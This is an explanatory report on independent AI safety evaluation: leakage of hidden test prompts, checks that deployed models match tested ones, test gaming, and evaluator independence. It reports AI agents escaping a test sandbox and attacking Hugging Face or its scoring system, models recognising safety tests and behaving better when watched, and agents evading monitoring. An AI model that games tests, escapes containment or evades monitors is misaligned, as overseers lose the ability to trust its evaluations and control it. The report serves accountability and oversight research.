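Scores leak very little about a hidden test compared with the developer's own logs. A developer needs many rounds of scores to learn much from them, but would have all 12,000 of AILuminate's hidden prompts in its logs after a single official run. Thousands of requests about bombs, poisons and fraud from one account would be easy to spot. To tune for a safeguard test, the developer needs only the questions. The Ladder and Thresholdout don't stop the prompts from leaking, because they only limit what the scores reveal.

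Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. Their possible remedies include never sending prompts to developers, and confirming with the developer's engineers that they won't record the prompts. The first rules out the usual way of testing most commercial products, and the second relies on the word of the company being tested.

An evaluator can slow the leak by sending only some of its prompts each time. Suppose it has 12,000 and uses a random 2,000 for each run. The score will be less precise, but still within about a point either way for a system with a violation rate of 5%. The first run exposes a sixth of the prompts. After six runs, the developer will have seen about two-thirds of them:

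$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 67\%$$

So this buys some time, but a developer that releases several models a year would soon have most of the test.

A model that acts as an agent may also get the answers itself. Angulo and colleagues discuss the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Accounts differ on whether the agents reached an answer key. OpenAI first said they did, while the independent investigation found that they were targeting the scoring system. Either way, running the test on an isolated computer did not stop the agents from reaching outside systems.

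The safest rule is to treat a prompt as public once it has gone to a developer's server. Under that rule, AILuminate's official set stops being hidden from a commercial developer after its first test, because the prompts may then be in the developer's logs. MLCommons has benchmarked 109 models across the AILuminate family, according to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. If MLCommons ran the open models itself, their developers did not see the questions.

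## How can evaluators verify what they tested and make every result public?

Keeping test prompts secret doesn't help if the developer submits a different system from the one it sells, as Qihoo 360 did with its antivirus. It also doesn't help if the system behaves differently during a test, or if nobody publishes bad results.

### Buying the product anonymously

The simplest way for evaluators to check that they are testing the same system customers use is to open an ordinary account, pay the ordinary price and run their tests through it. A developer that doesn't know which customer is the evaluator can't give that customer a special version. The evaluator also gets the same filters and system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its model) as other customers.

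An evaluator that buys access anonymously may still be identifiable from its prompts, so it would have to spread the test over several accounts and mix in harmless requests. Anonymous access also works poorly for dangerous-capability tests, because customers can't switch off a model's refusals.

It also covers only the product the evaluator bought. Companies often sell a model both as an app and through an API (a connection that lets other programs use it), and the two can have different system prompts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An evaluator testing Grok through the API would probably have missed all three.

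Buying from a reseller is riskier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints (a particular model from a particular service), 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on a medical exam through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through resellers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety test could understate or overstate the official model's harmfulness.

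The audit covered only three services, and these identity checks are probabilistic. But researchers had used shadow APIs in at least 187 papers, so some results published about famous models may have come from other models.

### Retesting after release

An evaluator that tested a model before release can buy the released version and repeat part of the test. Suppose Finch, the invented chatbot, had a violation rate of 2% in the first test. On 1,000 fresh prompts of the same kind, an unchanged Finch should score between about 1.1% and 2.9% in 95% of retests. A rate of 5% would show that something had changed, while 2.5% could easily be due to chance.

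Retesting measures safety directly, so if the developer has replaced the model with an equally safe one, Finch will pass, and arguably it should. But nobody can repeat three weeks of expert red-teaming after every update. For tests that take this much work, the evaluator needs an easier way to check whether the system is still the one it tested.

### Comparing the outputs of two services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question: do two services produce answers from the same distribution? Their method works roughly like this:

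1. The evaluator picks some prompts, such as 25 snippets of Wikipedia for the model to continue.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service it wants to check.
3. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It compares pairs from the same service with pairs from different services.

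Let *S* be the average number of matches, *P* the trusted copy and *Q* the other service. The distance between them is

$$D = S_{PP} + S_{QQ} - 2S_{PQ}$$

If answers from the same service match in 8 places on average, and answers from different services also match in 8, *D* is zero. If answers from different services match in 6, *D* is 4. To see whether chance could explain a *D* of 4, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two services many times and recalculates *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a *D* that large, the services probably differ.

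Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had watermarked or quantised, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. They then checked 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one. (Percy Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and Microsoft's endpoints all passed too.)

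Outsiders don't have a trusted copy of a closed model like GPT or Claude. An evaluator can instead save a few hundred ordinary answers during the official test and later compare them with answers from the public service. If the two sets match, the public service is probably running something very close to the tested system, at least for prompts like those.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because the same model can give measurably different outputs on different companies' software (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*).

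They also describe two ways for a dishonest provider to avoid detection. One is to use the cheap substitute for only some requests. If it answers a share *w* of them, the distance becomes

$$D_{\text{mixed}} = w^2 D$$

so a substitute that answers 20% of requests produces only 4% of the full distance. This fits what Cai and colleagues found with a quantised version of a large Llama model. Once it supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance.

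A developer can also recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the genuine model. This is easy if the auditor reuses a published set of prompts.

Filters are a bigger problem for safety evaluators. Suppose Larkspur, Finch's developer, removes a filter that used to block questions about poisons. Finch will continue Wikipedia articles exactly as before, so the comparison will detect no change, even though Finch has become more dangerous. A new system prompt that tells Finch to be more cheerful, on the other hand, could make it fail the comparison without affecting safety. An evaluator should therefore include some requests that the tested system only just refused, because those responses are the most likely to change if the safeguards do.

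### Cheaper alarms

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes taking one answer per prompt from the service and ranking it against about 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. This method works better than the original test when a provider answers only some requests with a substitute model. But the auditor needs the trusted copy's internal probabilities, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, so the method mainly suits models that anyone can download.

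*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest services. But 16 checks is a small sample, and a method that wrongly flagged one honest service in six would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

Other methods only try to detect that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the model's probabilities for possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. But only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

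A newer method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. They send random prompts three times each at the least random setting and keep the ones that get more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, which changes the mix of answers. They found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried.

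None of these alarms shows what changed or why. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Some changes are accidental. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An alarm still gives an evaluator a reason to retest and to ask the developer for an explanation.

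### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide much stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, and anyone can check the signature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this remote attestation.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how a safety test could use it:

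1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the secure area, and the evaluator loads its encrypted test.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a record of the model, the test and the result. The record identifies each file by a hash, a short code that changes if the file does.
3. The record goes into a public log.
4. When a customer uses the model later, secure hardware confirms that its hash matches the one in the log.

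This would also solve the biggest problem with hidden tests, because the developer would never see the prompts.

Their prototype was slow. It ran a small Llama model without a graphics processor (GPU) and cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU computing. Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid this approach, though, because newer GPUs have their own secure modes. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a speed loss of only about 1–3% with good settings. They didn't test the security itself. They also work for a company called Confidential.ai, but Cai and colleagues had already found a similar loss of about 3% under heavy use on an older chip.

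The signature covers only what was inside the secure area. If Larkspur's filter runs on another computer, or its app adds a system prompt before the message reaches the secure area, Larkspur can change either one and the hash will still match. The signed package therefore has to include the filters and system prompt.

The hash also has to belong to the right model. Schnabl and colleagues had to quantise their model to make it fit, and they suggest that a developer could deploy the full model while offering the audit of the quantised copy as a "valid approximation". The hardware can prove that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. On a test of general knowledge, the quantised model scored 51.4% and the original 58.9%.

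Finally, customers have to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the data centre. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an operator with physical access can forge these signatures, an attack that Intel and AMD consider out of scope. A developer with its own data centre has that access, so an evaluator would be better off using hardware the developer doesn't control.

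### The car that knew it was in a laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars, which cut their emissions only during official tests, could have passed every one of these identity checks, because the cars tested in the laboratory were the same as those sold to customers and ran the same software.

According to the US regulator's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars in the US case, according to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015).

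Road tests exposed the scheme because a car on a real road doesn't follow the laboratory test procedure. The regulator then told all car makers that it would add tests to detect such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). This warning revealed little that would help them evade the new tests, provided the regulator didn't describe those tests.

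### Models that recognise tests

AI models can also often tell that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, gave Anthropic's blackmail test to models from three Chinese developers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for recognising it.

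Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI developer doesn't have to build anything similar. Neo Research attributed the increase to models becoming more capable in general. That is plausible, because test scenarios are often contrived. If a model's inbox contains both a plan to shut it down and perfect material for blackmailing the engineer in charge, a capable model will recognize that it may be in a test.

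Recognising a test is also different from behaving differently in it. If a model does both, the effect on the score can be large. Suppose Finch recognises 80% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others and in 10% of similar situations in real use. The test will show a rate of

$$0.8 \times 0\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2\%$$

when the true rate is 10%. The error could also go the other way. A model that believes it is in a story may play along with something it would refuse to do in earnest, which would make the developer look worse than it deserves.

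For a road test of this kind, an evaluator could take real conversations, with the users' permission, and have the model continue them. It could also write each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. A large difference in behaviour would show that the ordinary score is unreliable. A small difference would be less informative, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Checking the model's reasoning for remarks like DeepSeek's helps, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

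The developer may be at fault, since it could train a model on test transcripts until the model learned to behave well only during tests. As with contaminated training data, a developer that knows about the problem shouldn't publish the score without a warning.

### Registering tests in advance

Evaluators can verify everything about a test and still mislead the public if only the good results come out. Medical researchers partly address this problem by registering clinical trials before they start. A registry entry for an AI safety test could list the system, the test, the settings, the number of attempts, the passing threshold and the date by which the result will be published. If Larkspur registers five red-team exercises and publishes the results of one, anyone can see that four results are missing.

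The evaluator can register a secret test without revealing it by publishing a hash of the plan beforehand and the plan itself later, so that people can check that nobody changed it. Registering before the run matters even with secure hardware, because whoever hosts the computer can unplug it before the result reaches the public log.

Evaluators also have to limit private attempts. If an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, five independent attempts give it a 41% chance of passing at least once, while two give it a 19% chance. But an evaluator can count attempts only if it controls the test, because a developer can run a public benchmark many times on its own computers before it registers anything.

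### What Arena's policy requires

Arena, the chatbot leaderboard formerly called LMArena, has some of the most detailed public rules on these questions. The table below is based on Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, and an undated, apparently later version titled *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Rule | What it helps prevent | What it still allows |
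|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, or will be able to use within two weeks | Ranking a version that nobody can get | Releasing a version made for the leaderboard alongside the main product |
| For an early listing, the developer confirms in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena delists the model if it differs | Swapping models at launch | A swap that Arena doesn't notice, since the policy describes no method for checking |
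| The model must stay available for at least 30 days | Withdrawing the model as soon as it has a rank | Withdrawing it on day 31 |
| Once the test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena releases the score | Withdrawing a bad score | Stopping the test of an unreleased model |
| A score from before release is preliminary until there are enough fresh votes | A lasting rank based on early luck | Some leftover luck, since the policy doesn't state how many votes are enough or whether the old ones still count |
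| Developers get the results for unreleased models privately | Nothing | Hiding bad results by never releasing the model |
| Developers may test several versions before release, within the limits of Arena's system | Nothing | Releasing only the version that scored best |

These rules would probably have kept Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick off the leaderboard, because it wasn't publicly available. They wouldn't have stopped Meta from testing 27 private versions, and readers still wouldn't have known about the ones that lost. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

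The rule against stopping a test is the best of these because it takes away the developer's choice before anyone knows the score. The rule on identical models would be stronger if Arena checked that developers followed it. Arena already has thousands of answers from the version it tested, and comparing them with answers from the released version would take little effort.

The April version also let the developer of a public model choose a system prompt for the test, so voters could be judging a chatbot with instructions that most customers don't get. The apparently later copy leaves out this permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

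A safety evaluator could borrow most of these rules but change the ones on private tests. Developers reasonably want private feedback to help them fix problems, and they could get it on a practice set. Every run on the official set would count, and the evaluator would publish every result, including failures. The evaluator could withhold the details of a successful attack until the developer has had time to fix the flaw, but should still publish the grade.

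### Testing without the developer's permission

A developer that dislikes these rules can prevent the test by refusing to take part, unless the evaluator can test the product as an ordinary customer. But customers have to accept the terms of service, which often restrict or discourage benchmarking. A safeguard test also consists largely of requests that break those terms, so the developer's automatic systems may suspend the tester's account before the test is finished.

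*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers commit to a legal and technical "safe harbour" for safety research in the public interest, which would protect researchers from being sued and their accounts from being suspended. Researchers need both protections because they can't finish a test without an account and may not dare to publish if they could be sued.

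A safe harbour would need conditions to keep criminals from using it by claiming to be researchers, such as reporting dangerous flaws to the developer first and not using them to harm anyone. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some similar protection. But it may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist advice, because that isn't necessarily a security flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needs to explicitly cover AI problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

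*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the governor's request, recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators but didn't argue for any particular bill. The recommendation doesn't itself protect researchers, and the restrictive terms that Abraham and Bucknall found a year later suggest that many developers hadn't removed the deterrent themselves. For now, a researcher's protection depends mostly on what each developer has promised.

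A safe harbour is also hard to combine with anonymous purchase, since a developer can't exempt an account from suspension without knowing whose it is. An independent body could solve this by keeping a confidential list of approved testers. If the developer suspended a tester's account, the body could confirm that it belonged to a researcher and get it restored. The developer would then know that the account was used for testing, so the tester would need a new one for the next test.

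## Does it matter who pays, picks and admits the evaluator?

Anyone can test a chatbot through an ordinary account, but an evaluator who wants to see training records, unreleased models or the developer's own test results needs an invitation, and someone has to pay for the work. A developer that controls both access and funding can end up with lenient evaluators without asking anyone to be lenient, because it can keep inviting the ones it likes.

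### Common Criteria, where the vendor hires the lab

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, and governments often ask for the certificate when buying them. The vendor picks and pays a commercial laboratory licensed by a national authority. The lab examines the product against a list of security claims, which the vendor may write itself. The authority then reviews the lab's work and issues the certificate. Certificates have traditionally carried a level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the lab examined the product, so a product can reach a high level on a short list of modest claims.

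Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, criticised these incentives in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Under an earlier American scheme, the government did the evaluations and paid for them. Once vendors paid instead, Anderson argued, a sensible vendor would shop around for the lab that asked the fewest questions, charged the least and finished soonest. A lab known for finding problems would lose business. The licensing authority could counter this by withdrawing licences from lax labs, but Anderson complained that this didn't seem to happen.

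Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, took apart two payment terminals that were common in British shops. Both were supposed to protect the customer's card details and PIN, and had sensors to detect anyone opening the case. The researchers got around the sensors by tapping the line between the card and the terminal, using a bent paper clip on one model and a needle pushed through a small drilled hole on the other. Many British cards of the time received the PIN unencrypted, so a criminal could record it along with enough data to copy the card's magnetic stripe.

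Both terminals had passed security evaluations, and the banking industry had described them as evaluated under Common Criteria. The British certification authority, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that they had been evaluated but never certified. This is a fair defence of the certificate, since the authority hadn't reviewed the work, but a weaker defence of the scheme, because a shopkeeper could hardly be expected to know that "evaluated" and "certified" meant different things.

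The study doesn't prove that a lab was lenient with a paying customer, because honest labs also miss things. To learn whether the payment arrangement affects what auditors report, someone has to change the arrangement and compare the reports.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) did this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories over two years. About half stayed in the old system, and the others got a new one:

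1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool.
3. The fee was fixed in advance, at a rate meant to cover the cost of a proper audit.
4. Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

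Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Unlike the repeat measurements, the auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations (a fifth of the typical spread between factories), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked in both systems at once and were more honest in the new one, so the gain didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

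This is the strongest evidence I know of that it matters who pays and picks the auditor, but it comes from one state and one industry. The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so either random assignment or the repeat measurements may account for nearly all of the effect.

### What would carry over to AI

Pooled fees and fixed pay would be easy to copy once someone has funded the pool. Repeat measurements might work even better for AI than for factories, because a factory's emissions vary from week to week, but a second evaluator can rerun a refusal test on the same saved checkpoint as the first.

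Broad judgements are harder to check this way. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A second team's estimate of 1.5 therefore wouldn't show that METR had been careless or dishonest.

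Random assignment is the hardest part to apply to AI, which has few qualified auditors. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can build up the rare expertise needed to study scheming and share it across several developers. That uses scarce experts efficiently, but it also means that every developer will keep dealing with the same ones. If three organisations can do a job and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left to choose from. Even choosing randomly between two would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator that had annoyed it.

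### Firms that sell training data and rank the results

Some evaluators also sell to the developers they rank. Scale AI sells training data and runs SEAL, a leaderboard with private test questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale while Scale was evaluating their models. Such a firm has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. It could also favour them by accident, if the people who write answers for training a model later judge that model.

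Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental version with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each standing in for the staff of one such firm. They chose these models because the two had almost the same score on Chatbot Arena. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies answer 805 new prompts. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better.

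| Judge | Preferred the copy trained by GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On an Arena-style scale, the copy trained by GPT-4o was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged. The choice of judge reversed the result, even though neither firm had leaked a question.

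The experiment can't show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" for each:

$$\frac{407 - 314}{407 + 314} \approx 12.9\% \qquad \frac{489 - 396}{489 + 396} \approx 10.5\%$$

They suggest the difference may reflect something about the two judges. But both fractions have the same numerator, 93 votes, and differ only because one copy was more popular overall. Either GPT-4o or Claude could be biased, or both could be somewhat biased. A third judge that had trained neither copy would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

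The size of the effect may not carry over to people, either. One AI model has a fairly consistent style, which its trainee will pick up, while a data firm employs many people who write differently and disagree about what a good answer is. Bansal and Maini also say that they don't see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings. (Maini also works for DatologyAI, which itself sells data curation.)

The simulation concerned helpfulness, but a safety benchmark could have the same problem. The suppliers that wrote AILuminate's prompts promised not to sell them to anyone else, but under the terms MLCommons describes, they could still sell a developer thousands of similar prompts.

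### The case for working inside the company

Anthropic had a METR team working inside the company from August 2026, and OpenAI announced its own pilot with embedded evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model just before release isn't enough:

- A model may do serious damage inside the company long before anyone releases it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.
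- Much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test.

Apollo isn't neutral, because it wants to do this work itself, but its first reason is hard to dispute. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the break-in.

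Bot Mutiny reports that METR embedded a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and read internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR got to read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that version as less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

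An outsider with a customer account could not have found this. METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers still had to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes this problem well. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its conclusions, but readers who can't see those grounds have to rely more on the evaluator's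 honesty and independence.

### The four evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The details below come from the evaluators' announcements and OpenAI's, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

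| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
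| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace |

Goodfire's role looks quite different from the others'. Mowshowitz thought it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and I agree. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which is odd for an outside check on the company.

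The terms for the others contain some real protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe Apollo's working conditions as essential to the deal.

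Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's restrictions. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any extra access that Transluce requests during the pilot. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive those results in the complete report.

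That last restriction weakens the main argument for embedding. Apollo's first reason was that dangers can arise in models nobody outside has seen, and the public will get no findings from Transluce about those models. Telling the board is much better than telling nobody, but the board is part of the organisation being evaluated.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee worried about safety might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

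OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired him, which may have biased him against the company, but the published terms do fall well short of what Altman promised.

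In September, OpenAI also listed four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding about the company's past conduct, because the company can't change what it has already done.

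### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

Evaluators have written standards of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. Transluce plans to report on its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, so it is working to rules it helped to write. (AMTSO faced the opposite complaint, that the companies under test had too much influence over the standard.)

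In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The Forum asks that embedded evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from retaliation. It also says companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. If Goodfire is in effect a contractor, its arrangement could fail the condition on other business.

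In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that these organisations are independent at all. He traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, which fund evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies and their shareholders' charities had the same links to the groups that monitor oil companies. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after learning the full details.

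The comparison with oil is only partly convincing. Many of these charities fund AI safety because they think AI could be catastrophic, so their influence might make an evaluator too alarmed as easily as too lenient. Too much alarm would still be a bias that readers would want to know about, but a developer would have no reason to pay for it.

People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, which he read and did not find reassuring. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest one at a time, with examples.

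The simplest gap in AEF-1's checklist is that it covers only current jobs. The question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman says that one of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and that the checklist answer was still "No". He also cites a METR contributor who had recently left OpenAI and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. In a third case, a former consultant to OpenAI co-wrote a Transluce study of a model whose system card listed him as a contributor.

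Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, which counts somewhat in METR's favour, since an evaluator that wanted to hide the conflict could have relied on the "No". AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which seems to cover job talks even though the specific question doesn't. Still, most people will assume a checklist is complete. None of Bak-Coleman's examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding, but his argument doesn't require that, because disclosure rules exist for cases where nobody can tell whether one did.

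This gap would be easy to close. The journal PNAS treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the 48 months before a paper's submission. AEF-1 could set a similar period and also cover job offers and applications.

AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman, it doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. It isn't obvious which way this history with both developers would bias Goodfire, if at all.

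### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman's most troubling objection is that an evaluator may soften its findings so the developer invites it back. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every evaluator that depends on invitations has this conflict.

Suppose a developer invites an evaluator back with a probability of *r* after each assessment. The expected total number of assessments, including the first, is

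$$\frac{1}{1 - r}$$

An evaluator whose reports are always mild can expect ten assessments if *r* is 90%, while one whose reports are always harsh can expect two and a half if *r* is 60%. This matters even when the developer doesn't pay the evaluator, because an embedded evaluator can't write a report without access.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but they had not finalised the details when Transluce announced the pilot. OpenAI may therefore see how Transluce handles the pilot before deciding how much access to give it for the second assessment. I don't think this means Transluce will go easy on OpenAI, but Transluce would be in a stronger position if it already had a signed agreement for the second assessment.

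METR's experience is some evidence against the worry that developers will drop evaluators who criticize them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described several ways for an agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI then signed METR up for more work. METR also contradicted Anthropic over the early-warning threshold. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and dropping it would look bad. A developer might be more willing to drop a smaller group, and outsiders will rarely hear about a criticism that an evaluator left out.

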